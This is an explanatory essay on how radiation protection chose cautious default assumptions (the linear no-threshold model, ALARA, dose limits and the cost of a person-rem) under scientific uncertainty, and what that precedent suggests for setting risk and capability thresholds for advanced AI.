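# Conservative default assumptions under scientific uncertainty: radiation protection as a precedent for AI risk tolerance

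## The low-dose problem and the two rules built on it

Regulators often have to write rules for a hazard before anyone knows how dangerous it is. They usually adopt a default assumption, which is a standing choice of model or value to use where evidence is missing or inconclusive. Most such defaults lean towards caution. Radiation protection, which aims to limit people's exposure to ionizing radiation from reactors, X-ray machines and radioactive materials, has relied on cautious defaults for about seventy years. Its record is now relevant to advanced AI, because companies and governments have to decide how much risk to accept from it with very little evidence. People disagree about whether radiation protection is a model for that decision or a warning.

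Radiation protection is based mainly on two rules. The linear no-threshold model, or LNT, is the assumption that added cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, down to zero dose. ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", is the duty to reduce doses below the legal limit as far as is reasonable. ALARA is a policy, but it depends heavily on LNT's claim about biology, because if every dose carries some risk, any further reduction has some benefit.

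### LNT as a formula

LNT fits on one line:

$$\text{added risk} = \text{slope} \times \text{dose}$$

The dose is measured in sieverts or, in the United States, in rem (1 sievert = 100 rem, and 1 rem = 1,000 millirem). Both units weight the energy the body absorbs by how much biological harm that type of radiation does. Many studies instead report the unweighted energy in gray; for X-rays and gamma rays, one gray equals one sievert. The slope is the extra lifetime chance of cancer per unit of dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that issues recommendations for the field, puts it at 5.5% per sievert, according to *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* of low-level radiation (2017). A rounder figure of 5% per sievert, for fatal cancer, is also widely used.

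A person who receives the full US limit for members of the public, 100 millirem a year, for 70 years accumulates 7,000 millirem (7 rem, or 0.07 sievert). At 5% per sievert, that dose adds 0.35 percentage points to the person's risk of dying of cancer. The same 0.35 appears in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026. About 20% of Americans die of cancer anyway, so the person's risk rises from 20% to 20.35%. Among 10,000 people exposed at the limit all their lives, about 2,000 would die of cancers unrelated to that exposure, and LNT predicts 35 further deaths.

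The slope comes mostly from people who received far larger doses, mainly survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom the Life Span Study has followed since 1950. The *Restatement* reports that at 1 gray, survivors' risk of dying from a solid cancer (any cancer other than blood cancers such as leukaemia) was up by half, and their risk of dying from leukaemia had quadrupled. Survivors' risk tracks dose in a roughly straight line down to about 0.1 gray. Below that, chance variation and small biases start to hide whatever effect there is, and LNT continues the line to zero.

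*Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003) shows five curves that could fit the high-dose data, including LNT's straight line. Small doses might do less harm than LNT predicts, do no harm below a threshold, or even protect people (hormesis). They might also do more harm per unit than large doses, for example if a small group of people is unusually sensitive. LNT is therefore a cautious assumption but not the most cautious one available, and Brenner and colleagues expected it to understate some cancer risks and overstate others.

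Their case for the straight line rests on physics. At 10 milligray of X-rays, one electron track, or at most a few widely spaced ones, crosses a typical cell nucleus. The tracks are too far apart for their damage to combine. At a tenth of that dose, a tenth as many cells are hit, but each of those cells undergoes the same kind of damage and the same repair process. The number of resulting cancers should therefore also fall to a tenth. The argument assumes that cells respond independently, and it weakens if damaged cells influence one another or if a small dose triggers extra repair. Experiments have found the repair effect, but it lasts only a day or two, and nobody has shown that it removes the risk altogether.

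### Why counting cancers cannot settle it

It is hard to choose between the curves by counting cancers among people who received small doses, because cancer is so common. *Radiation Dose Reconstruction for Epidemiologic Uses* (National Academies, 1995) works through a case in which 10,000 Americans each receive 10 milligray and are followed until they die. A standard risk model predicts about 7.5 cancer deaths from the radiation, on top of roughly 1,800 that would happen anyway. The 1,800 is an average, and by chance alone the count in a group that size will typically fall about 38 above or below it, so an excess of seven or eight deaths is too small to detect.

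A bigger study helps, but slowly. Suppose $N$ people each receive dose $D$, the slope is $s$, and the ordinary chance of dying from cancer is $p$. The radiation adds about $NsD$ deaths, while the scatter in ordinary deaths is about $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. For the extra deaths to stand out they have to exceed the scatter by some factor $z$, conventionally about 2, which means

$$N > \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{(sD)^2}$$

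The study size needed to measure an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the dose, so a dose ten times smaller needs a study a hundred times larger. Brenner and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that 500 people were enough to measure the effect of 1 sievert. It would then take 50,000 at 0.1 sievert and about 5 million at 0.01. The 500 is hypothetical and serves only to show how fast the numbers grow. *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population After a Nuclear Accident*, which draws on United Nations estimates, gives a larger figure for 0.1 sievert, with two perfectly matched groups of 100,000 people each.

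Real public exposures are usually much smaller than any of these. The NRC cites studies of air emissions from 412 licensed facilities, most of which gave people nearby no more than 1 millirem a year. Over 70 years, 1 millirem a year adds up to 0.0007 sievert. For that dose, with a 20% baseline and a slope of 5% per sievert, the inequality above requires a study of around half a billion people, more than live in the United States. Researchers would also need to know the ordinary cancer rate exactly. Populations differ in smoking, diet and health care, and a difference in smoking that shifted cancer deaths by a tenth of a percentage point would be almost thirty times the size of the effect under study.

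Brenner and colleagues concluded that there is good evidence of extra cancers in humans at doses as low as about 10–50 millisieverts for a single exposure and 50–100 millisieverts for one spread over time. A lifetime of exposure at the US public limit adds up to 70 millisieverts, which is within the second range. Most of the doses that regulators and nuclear plants argue about are well below that range.

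In his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called a question trans-scientific if it is a question of fact that scientists can state in their own terms but cannot answer. Low-dose radiation was his leading example. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays (an older unit, here roughly 30 rem) doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the response is linear, 150 millirem should raise the rate by half a percent. This prediction mattered for policy because standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about that size for the public. Testing it directly would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%. If the experimenters found no effect, they still could not say the dose was harmless, only that any effect was probably smaller than they could detect.

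A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had conflated questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for LNT because we will almost certainly never be able to count the cancers caused by 1 millirem a year, but a better understanding of how cells handle damage might one day favour one curve over the rest. Until then, a regulator who drops LNT has to replace it with another unproven curve. Seel and Stein argue for lighter nuclear regulation in *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure*, but even they consider hormesis, or any other alternative, no more provable than LNT.

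Large studies of radiation workers have extended the evidence to lower doses. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) covers 309,932 people in France, the United Kingdom and the United States who wore personal dose meters. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) found that solid-cancer deaths in this group increased by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%, according to the Australian regulator's summary, *Low dose exposure to ionising radiation and cancer risk* (ARPANSA, 2023). That is very close to the figure for the bomb survivors, although the workers received their doses in small amounts over years, which many experts had expected to be less harmful.

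The Million Person Study, a US project that covers groups from nuclear plant workers to submariners, gives a more mixed picture. *Mortality among U.S. Industrial Radiographers Exposed to Ionizing Radiation, 1969-2019* reports a clear rise in leukaemia among these workers, who X-ray welds and pipes. It found no significant link with solid cancers after excluding lung cancer and mesothelioma, where smoking and asbestos could confuse the result. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) sums up both projects as supporting a linear association for some cancers so far. That is decent support for a straight line at tens of millisieverts, but the line is still an assumption at a fraction of a millisievert.

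### Dose limits and ALARA

The legal dose limit in the United States is 100 millirem a year for members of the public and 5 rem a year for workers. For some injuries, a limit can separate safe doses from unsafe ones. Skin burns, for example, happen only above a certain dose, so regulators can find that dose, subtract a margin, and be confident that nobody below the limit will get burned. Cancer has no known threshold. Under LNT, doses below the limit still carry some cancer risk, and the limit marks the most risk that regulators will tolerate.

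The remaining risk depends on how close to the limit people get. A worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts, which by the formula would add 10 percentage points to their chance of dying from cancer. A plant could expose its whole workforce this way without breaking any dose limit. ALARA addresses doses that are already below the limit. The idea goes back to the ICRP's 1959 recommendations, which asked for doses "as low as practicable"; the wording later became "reasonably achievable" to stress that cost and effort count. In 2021 the NRC explained that a plant complies if it has taken reasonable steps to track doses and, where necessary, reduce them, even if they are not the lowest physically possible.

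NRC guidance puts a number on "reasonable" by valuing each person-rem of avoided dose at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. Person-rem measure the total dose across a group, so one person-rem could be one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. A shield that spares ten workers half a rem each avoids 5 person-rem. It is worth installing at $20,000, or $4,000 per person-rem, but at $50,000, or $10,000 per person-rem, the plant has good grounds to leave it out.

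The arithmetic depends on LNT, because adding small doses across people makes sense only if risk is proportional to dose. *Effective dose in medicine* makes the same point about adding up one person's exposures. If harm began only above a threshold of one rem, and those ten workers had no other exposure, sparing them half a rem each would prevent no harm and any money spent on the shield would be wasted.

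A regulator can accept LNT without adopting ALARA, and stop at a fixed limit. Seel and Stein give the example of benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculates its risk with a linear no-threshold model, then enforces a maximum concentration without pressing companies to reduce it further. The NRC's 2026 proposal would also separate the two rules by keeping a linear model and removing ALARA from the regulations. Someone who thinks radiation rules are too strict may therefore be objecting to the biology, to the limits, or to the duty to go below them, and evidence against one of these is not necessarily evidence against the others.

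### The counterpart in AI

Weinberg also counted very rare accidents as trans-scientific, and this part of his reasoning applies most closely to AI. Estimates at the time put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that by experience would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and calculating it from the failure rates of parts is suspect because nobody can prove that the list of possible failures is complete. Developers of the most capable AI models likewise have to decide on safeguards before anyone can measure the chance that a model will cause or enable a catastrophe. Those decisions involve two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or government will accept, for example a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand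 people. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers stricter safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Testers can at least try to measure a capability, much as a badge measures a worker's dose. Converting that measurement into a probability of harm takes a further assumption, equivalent to the slope in LNT, and AI developers have no data comparable to the survivor data for estimating it.

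## How a default assumption is chosen, and who should choose it

LNT is one of dozens of defaults. Agencies that regulate toxic chemicals need defaults at almost every stage of their work, and by around 1980 the American agencies were drawing as much criticism for their methods as for their decisions. Congress asked for a study, which was published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (National Academies, 1983). Specialists call it the Red Book, and it supplied much of the vocabulary for later arguments about defaults.

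The report started from how little was known about which chemicals cause cancer. An agency that waited for proof in humans would hardly ever act, because scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 substances to human cancer. Some 1,500 had reportedly caused cancer in animals, and researchers had tested only about 7,000 of the more than 5 million known chemicals.

### Where the data run out

The committee divided risk assessment, the work of estimating how large a risk is, into four steps:

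- Hazard identification establishes whether a substance causes a disease at all.
- Dose-response assessment estimates how the chance of disease changes with the dose.
- Exposure assessment estimates how many people receive the substance, and how much of it.
- Risk characterization combines the dose-response and exposure estimates into a figure for the harm, with its uncertainties.

For a nuclear plant, hazard identification is the finding that radiation causes cancer. LNT and its slope belong to dose-response assessment. Exposure assessment estimates the doses to workers and neighbours, and risk characterization gives the expected number of cancers.

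At many points in these steps, the evidence does not determine what the assessor should do next. The committee counted 25 such points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. At each one, an assessor usually has several scientifically defensible choices, which the committee called inference options. Suppose a chemical gives rats benign tumours. Some benign tumours probably turn malignant and some probably don't, so an assessor can reasonably count them as evidence of cancer or leave them out. Counting them makes a finding of hazard more likely, so it is usually the more conservative option. For other choices, no option is always the more conservative one. Adding up all types of tumour can turn several slight increases into a significant result, but it can also hide a strong increase in one type.

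The widest gap is at low doses. The largest animal study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises the tumour rate by 1%. Agencies often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. To estimate those risks, they have to extend a curve to lower doses, as LNT does for radiation, and the result depends heavily on the curve they choose. The committee cited calculations for dimethylnitrosamine, a potent carcinogen, in which three standard models put the dose that causes cancer in one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. A regulator who used the last model would allow 90 times as much as one who used the first. The method used to convert a rat's dose into a human's can then change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35.

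The linear default for chemicals came from the radiation debate. Until the 1950s, regulators set radiation limits much as they did for ordinary poisons, by taking a specified exposure and applying a safety factor. During the controversy over fallout from nuclear weapons tests, evidence emerged that radiation might have no safe threshold for cancer, and then that chemicals might not either. By 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had inhalation risk estimates for 38 of the 189 air pollutants that Congress had listed as hazardous, all based on the assumption that the chemical acts like radiation at low doses.

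### Fixing the choice in advance

If assessors choose their assumptions chemical by chemical, an agency can pick cautious ones for substances it wants to regulate and lenient ones for those it would rather not, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The 1983 committee also pointed out that an honest scientist's choice mixes facts, experience and personal values, which even the scientist would find hard to separate.

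Its remedy was the written inference guideline, which sets an option, such as the mathematical model to use at low doses, before anyone applies it to a particular substance. That option is a default, and assessors may depart from it when a substance turns out to be unusual. An agency could be just as consistent by making the same choices out of habit, but if the rule were unwritten, companies and the public could not know it or challenge it.

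The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and distinguished them from risk management, which is deciding what to do about a risk in light of costs, politics and engineering. Using a linear model is risk assessment policy, while deciding whether to tolerate the deaths it predicts at the dose limit is risk management.

Some reformers wanted to move risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies and into an independent scientific body. The idea was appealing at the time because, as Goldstein recalls in *Risk Assessment and the Interface Between Science and Law*, the perception that the EPA was using science for political ends had eroded public confidence, and the Reagan administration replaced the agency's head soon after the report came out.

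The committee still rejected the move. Relocating the assessors would not give them better data, and it would slow their answers to questions regulators needed answered. A comparison of existing agencies showed no clear advantage for any one structure. The plan was also based on the assumption that separation would divide the science from the policy, but the committee had found policy choices throughout the science. It instead asked agencies to keep the distinction clear in their documents. It said that written assessments should state the basis for each choice of option, outside scientists should review the important ones, and a standing board should keep the guidelines up to date.

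### LNT "as a policy matter"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1991 radiation protection rule follows this scheme closely, and the Commission retraced its reasoning in the 2026 proposal. The commissioners considered it established that radiation increases certain cancers at high doses and dose rates, but "not firmly established" that it does so at very low doses or that any effect there is proportional to dose. They adopted LNT "as a policy matter" because they had no convincing evidence of a threshold and did not fully understand low-dose effects. In the Red Book's terms, hazard identification was settled, and LNT was the inference option that filled a gap in dose-response assessment.

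That reasoning also assigns the burden of proof. Anyone who wants the NRC to assume a threshold has to produce convincing evidence of one, while nobody has to prove that a millirem causes cancer. Either proof could require studying hundreds of millions of people, so whichever side has the burden will probably lose, and assigning it nearly decides the question.

Setting dose limits required a further decision about how much risk workers should have to tolerate, which biology could not settle. The NRC set its limit so that workers' risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries that do not involve radiation. The ICRP also assumed that risk rises linearly with dose, but it was then lowering its recommended limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, and the NRC declined to follow.

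### How cautious should a default be?

The National Academies returned to default assumptions in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of how the EPA assessed hazardous air pollutants. The EPA's 1986 guidelines told assessors to use a linear low-dose model "in the absence of adequate information to the contrary". The committee identified three grounds for this default, two of them scientific. The linear model had substantial support, with no rival strong enough to displace it for most chemicals, and it gave higher risk estimates than most plausible alternatives. The third ground was a policy judgment that an agency should lean towards caution when it does not know which model is right.

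Committee members agreed that the EPA was right to have defaults and should explain them better, but they could not agree on how cautious the defaults should be. Some wanted models that were unlikely to seriously understate a risk, and others wanted the estimate most likely to be true. In the end, the committee printed two opposing papers by its own members.

In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Adam Finkel argues that an agency should consider only models that knowledgeable scientists find plausible, and then adopt the one that tends to give higher risk estimates. His main reason is that underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. Overestimation wastes money, but underestimation leads to more deaths than society would have accepted had it known the truth, and Congress and the public have shown that they mind underestimation more.

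Finkel also argued on statistical grounds that an estimate that looks very cautious may be close to what a neutral person would use. Suppose the middle estimate of a risk is $X$, with a standard error of a factor of ten in either direction. The high possibilities lie much further from $X$ in absolute terms than the low ones, so they raise the average to about $14X$, compared with about $19X$ for the 90th percentile. This argument is good for uncertain quantities, such as the slope in LNT, but it is much weaker for the choice between LNT and a threshold. If the only possibilities at some low dose are LNT's estimate and zero, the average must be lower than LNT's estimate, by an amount that depends on the probability given to each.

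Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* that an assessment should summarize current scientific knowledge, including the uncertainty, and leave the weighing of errors to the officials who manage the risk. They wrote that if assessors hand over a single cautious number, whoever picks the cautious assumptions has effectively set the policy. In their view, Finkel's traveller would want to know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance of taking more than an hour, rather than be given one padded figure.

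McClellan and North did not object to cautious defaults where specific evidence was missing, and Finkel, like them, wanted assessors to report uncertainty. Both sides would probably have started with a linear model. They disagreed mainly about how much evidence it should take to abandon it.

### When to give up a default

The EPA's guidelines allowed departures from a default on "adequate evidence" but did not define the term. The 1994 committee found that, in practice, the agency departed from a default when it believed that knowledgeable scientists had reached a consensus in favour of doing so. It relied on its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to tell it when there was such a consensus.

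One such case involved several chemicals and unleaded gasoline, which caused kidney tumours in male rats but not in female rats or other species. The chemicals bind to a protein that male rats produce in large amounts and that has not been detected in humans. The bound protein builds up in the kidney and damages it. In 1991, with the board's endorsement, the EPA stopped treating tumours caused solely in this way as evidence of danger to humans. The board was less persuaded by a similar argument about liver tumours in mice exposed to trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. It called the proposed mechanism "plausible but unproven", and the EPA kept the default.

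Finkel proposed a stricter rule, under which the EPA would replace a default only on persuasive evidence, reflected in a general consensus of scientists, that the new model "represents the conservative end of the spectrum of plausible assumptions". A cautious default is already at that end, so in most cases a less cautious model could replace it only once scientists no longer considered the default plausible.

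McClellan and North thought this standard was so strict that it would freeze risk estimates and discourage the research that might correct them. In their example, the default method gave an upper estimate of 1.6% for the lifetime cancer risk from breathing one part per million of formaldehyde. After researchers measured how much formaldehyde penetrates nasal tissue, the estimate fell to 0.28% with data from rats and to 0.033% with data from monkeys, whose breathing is more like ours. Finkel also expected research to lower estimates, because he thought far more effort went into testing less cautious models than more cautious ones. He saw this as a reason to start with high estimates.

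The full committee did not recommend a test. It considered the required strength of evidence a policy question and urged the EPA only to be more precise about it. Fifteen years later, another National Academies committee, which included Finkel, did recommend a test. Its report, *Science and Decisions* (2009), advised the EPA to replace a default when an alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible than the default.

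Suppose, for example, that scientists put an 80% probability on a threshold for some chemical and 20% on a linear response. Finkel's rule would keep the linear default, because a 20% chance is surely enough to make it plausible. Under the 2009 rule, the agency could well switch to a threshold. McClellan and North would give officials both estimates, with their probabilities, and let them decide. LNT for radiation would probably pass both Finkel's test and the 2009 test, since no other dose-response curve has general support.

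Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, described risk analysts as divided between those who favor "hard" defaults, which only a substantial body of evidence can change, and those who favor science-based defaults, which give way to whatever specific information is available. He thought both kinds were useful and neither position was complete.

### Whose values?

Choosing a deliberately cautious default involves a value judgment, and many people have objected to scientists making that judgment inside a technical document. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, the White House's 1990 Regulatory Program argued that responsible officials should decide the size of a safety margin, and that assessors should not hide one inside an apparently scientific estimate.

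Some philosophers doubt that scientists could keep such judgments out even if they tried. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that before accepting a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to decisions that researchers make before they reach a conclusion, such as how to classify borderline tumours on slides from rats exposed to dioxin.

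A simple calculation shows where the values come in. Suppose a regulator has to act on either a linear model, which has probability $p$ of being right, or a threshold model, which has probability $1-p$. Acting on the threshold model when the linear one is true causes harm $U$ from under-regulation. Acting on the linear model when there is a threshold wastes $O$ through over-regulation. The linear model is the better choice in expectation when

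$$pU > (1-p)\,O, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{O}{O+U}$$

If over-regulation and under-regulation are equally bad, the regulator should use whichever model is more likely. If under-regulation is nine times as bad, a 10% chance that the linear model is right is enough to justify using it. Evidence can help us estimate that chance, but someone still has to decide how many dollars of wasted precaution are as bad as one preventable death.

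An obvious reply is that scientists should report only $p$. MacGillivray (2019) takes a similar view in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, which defends value-neutral risk assessment. The argument from inductive risk depends on treating science as null hypothesis testing, in which a researcher either rejects a hypothesis or fails to, and MacGillivray considers that a poor model of what risk assessors do or should do.

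The argument that assessors can leave value judgments to officials is fair for the last step of an assessment, where an official can receive two estimates and a probability, but it is less convincing for the earlier steps. The 1994 committee noted that data cannot determine the probability $p$ that one theory of cancer is right and another wrong, so $p$ is somebody's opinion. By the time anyone offers it, assessors have made dozens of smaller choices about tumours, species and statistics, and nobody could work through every combination of options. Careful reporting leaves fewer value judgments and makes them easier to see, but does not eliminate them.

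The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 1995 that agencies routinely exaggerate how much of a standard for toxic substances comes from science, because this spares them from defending the policy choices behind it. She called this the "science charade". An explicit default is a reasonable remedy. Officials still make a value judgment, but they make it once, in public, before they know which company or chemical it will affect. If they later want to treat one chemical differently, they have to announce the departure and give reasons. The NRC did well in this respect in 1991, when it labelled LNT as policy.

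The 1994 committee found, however, that the EPA had left several defaults unstated. For example, the agency had no general rule for which compounds of a metal to treat as carcinogenic when it had evidence on only some of them. Assessors still have to assume something in such cases, and their assumption is a default that nobody has examined. The opposite danger is that an agency applies its criteria for departing from defaults too rigidly and turns them into fixed rules.

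Many members of the 1994 committee thought that representatives chosen directly or indirectly by the public should weigh society's values in choosing a default. Others replied that the choice requires scientific knowledge and that experts should speak up. The two positions are compatible if scientists assess how plausible each model is and accountable officials decide how cautious to be.

A company that develops one of the most capable AI models usually also sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model. It therefore does both risk assessment, which is estimating what a model can do and how likely that is to lead to harm, and risk management, which is deciding how much harm to accept. It also chooses the default, the rule for what to assume after an ambiguous test. Its frontier safety framework is its published policy on how it will assess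 and limit severe risks from such models. The 1983 committee's case against institutional separation does little to justify giving one company all these roles. The committee was thinking of public agencies that assess other people's products, whereas an AI developer assesses its own and loses money if the answer is unfavourable. The manipulation the committee worried about would be easy here, because a company could decide after a borderline result that the test had been too sensitive. It can make that harder by writing down in advance what it will assume if the results are unclear, and by asking outsiders to review any departure, but neither step entitles it to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

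## How layers of caution multiply, and the cost of the last increment of safety

Even when an agency has good reasons for each of its cautious defaults, its final estimate can be far too high, because assessors usually multiply their inputs. To estimate the harm from a factory's emissions, an assessor multiplies the amount released by the share that reaches people and by the cancer risk per unit of exposure. If each figure is somewhat too high, the product can be much too high.

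### Multiplying upper estimates

Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors, each of which follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Suppose also that each factor's 95th percentile, which the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is 3.16 times its median. An assessor who uses the 95th percentile for all three factors gets $3.16^3$, or 31.6, times the median risk. The 95th percentile of the product is only about 7.3 times the median, because three independent factors will rarely all be so high at once.

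Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the spread of a sum of $n$ independent quantities grows with $\sqrt{n}$ rather than with $n$. If $u$ is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median for a single factor, then

$$\text{product of the upper values} = u^{\,n}, \qquad \text{true 95th percentile} = u^{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $u = 3.16$, and everything expressed as a multiple of the median risk, the gap widens quickly:

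| Number of factors | Product of upper values | True 95th percentile | Average | Chance that the true risk exceeds the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.3 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 | about 1 in 450 |
| 5 | 316 | 13 | 3.4 | about 1 in 8,500 |

These figures assume that the three factors are independent and that the assessor sets every one of them high. If the factors always rose and fell together, 31.6 would be the 95th percentile. If the assessor set one factor at its upper value and the other two at their medians, the result would be 3.16 times the median, which is only about the 83rd percentile. Anyone who objects that an estimate compounds caution therefore has to show how many of its inputs are cautious. The same is true of any chain of estimates, including one that runs from an AI model's test score to a probability of catastrophe.

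The best-known criticism is Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). In their example, an assessor who doubles the expected value of each of five independent factors overstates the expected risk by a factor of 32. They also found that the assumptions at almost every step of an EPA cancer assessment raised the risk estimate. The agency often assumed that plants ran at full capacity. For one group of chemical plants, its early estimate of benzene emissions was about five times its final one. To estimate the highest individual risk, it assumed that a person spends their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It converted animal doses to human ones by surface area instead of weight, which raises the estimated risk by a factor of about 13 with data from mice and about 6 with data from rats.

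Nichols and Zeckhauser also reported an attempt to measure the combined effect for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. Decision analysts varied only three choices: a linear or nonlinear dose-response curve, dose conversion by surface area or weight, and data from mice or rats. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. That range measures disagreement between models, and nobody knows where in it the truth lies. Dose conversion can account for only a small part of the range. Most of the rest probably comes from the curve, since linear models often give estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives. One large choice can therefore matter more than many small ones, and an agency that cut every other margin would still have to defend the linear default.

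### Which risks look largest

Risk estimates are exaggerated by different amounts, so regulators can rank risks wrongly. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking could still be correct. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and the assessor overstates A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who restricts B may push people towards the more dangerous substance.

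Cautious assumptions tend to exaggerate risks most where knowledge is poorest. People count deaths in car crashes quite accurately, so cautious assumptions can't change the estimates much, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely varied by factors of 100 or more. Nichols and Zeckhauser suspected that, as a result, cancer rules were taking money and attention from more certain dangers.

They proposed regulating on the expected value of a risk. Suppose one chemical gives people a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer each year, and another is 95% likely to be harmless and 5% likely to carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who looks at upper bounds will prefer the first, although the second has an expected risk of 1 in 20,000, half that of the first.

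That is a convincing argument against treating the upper bound as the risk, although someone still has to supply the 95% and the 5%. An official who wants extra caution can add it once, when choosing a policy, instead of at every step of the estimate.

### The layers in radiation protection

In its 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described radiation protection as having taken a "layered precautionary approach". LNT is the first layer, the legal dose limit is the second and ALARA is the third. Operators add their own targets, which are often much stricter than the law requires.

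ALARA has long included numerical levels for routine releases from reactors. The public dose limit is 100 millirem a year, but under its design rules the NRC expects plants to consider further controls until their releases give people no more than 3 millirem a year through water and 5 through air. Below those levels, a plant need not add equipment if its cost per unit of dose avoided exceeds a set amount.

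Workers' doses have also been far below the limit. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Reports Lowest Average Occupational Dose Ever For Power Plant Workers* (2008), the average worker at an American nuclear plant received about 160 millirem a year on the job, or 3% of the 5 rem allowed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the ISOE Programme, 2021* (2025) reports that such doses have fallen steadily worldwide since the early 1990s. It attributes this partly to ALARA, and also to new technology, changes to plant design and better water chemistry.

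Under LNT, forty years at 160 millirem a year would add about 0.3 percentage points to a worker's chance of dying from cancer, compared with 10 points for forty years at the 5 rem limit. If LNT is right, the limit alone would leave workers at substantial risk, and most of their protection comes from the layers of caution that account for the 31-fold gap between the two doses. A further reduction is wasteful only if it costs more than it is worth, and to judge that, an operator needs to put a price on the dose avoided.

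### The price of a person-rem

The NRC derives its value of $5,200 per person-rem, the unit of total dose across a group, by multiplying two numbers:

$$\$9.0\text{ million per death} \times 0.00058\text{ deaths per person-rem} \approx \$5{,}200\text{ per person-rem}$$

The $9.0 million is the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The second number is the EPA's estimate of fatal cancer risk per unit of dose, calculated on the assumption that LNT is correct.

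In 1975, published estimates of the value of avoiding one person-rem of radiation dose ranged from $10 to $980, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose $1,000 as an interim figure. It raised this to $2,000 in 1995 and later to $5,200, in 2014 dollars. The rule on reactor releases still uses the interim $1,000, so at least one layer of protection is now less cautious than the agency's current valuation would justify.

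In a hypothetical case, a maintenance job would give a crew a total dose of 40 person-rem, and the plant can add protective measures one at a time.

| Measures taken | Total cost | Remaining dose (person-rem) | Extra cost per extra person-rem avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40 | |
| Temporary shielding | $20,000 | 25 | $1,333 |
| Shielding and cleaning the pipes | $70,000 | 13 | $4,167 |
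| Shielding, cleaning and a remote-controlled tool | $160,000 | 8 | $18,000 |

At $5,200 per person-rem, the plant should shield the area and clean the pipes, but stop before buying the tool. The tool alone costs $90,000 and avoids 5 person-rem, or about 0.003 expected deaths, which works out to $31 million per death prevented. A manager who looked only at the whole package might still buy it, because the package costs $160,000 and avoids 32 person-rem, an average of $5,000 per person-rem.

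The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded in 2026 that nuclear plant operators had often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point", until people came to expect plants to use any existing method of reducing dose. It also found that the amounts operators were willing to spend per person-rem varied widely and were generally significantly higher than the NRC's own value.

*The values and the uses of the reference monetary value* (Andresz et al., 2020) describes an international survey covering 220 reactors, 176 of which had a price for avoided radiation dose. Among operators with a single price, it ranged from about €4,500 to €50,000 per person-rem. The American company Exelon used between roughly €18,000 and €71,000, with higher prices at plants that ranked worse for radiation protection. The NRC's figure at the time was $2,000. Operators also said it was not uncommon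 for them to go ahead with projects that cost more than these prices justified. On their lawyers' advice, eight American plants had stopped using a price.

Some of this spending has little to do with fear of small doses. The NRC explained in 2022 that power plants value a person-rem more highly because of "manpower constraints" and labour costs. A skilled welder who gets close to the annual limit can't do more radiation work that year, so the operator must find and train a replacement. Sparing that welder a rem saves money even if the rem would have done no harm. About half of the operators who answered the survey directly also paid more per unit of dose for more heavily exposed workers, deliberately protecting the people at greatest risk. A high benchmark is therefore weak evidence of irrational caution unless we know what the operator was paying for.

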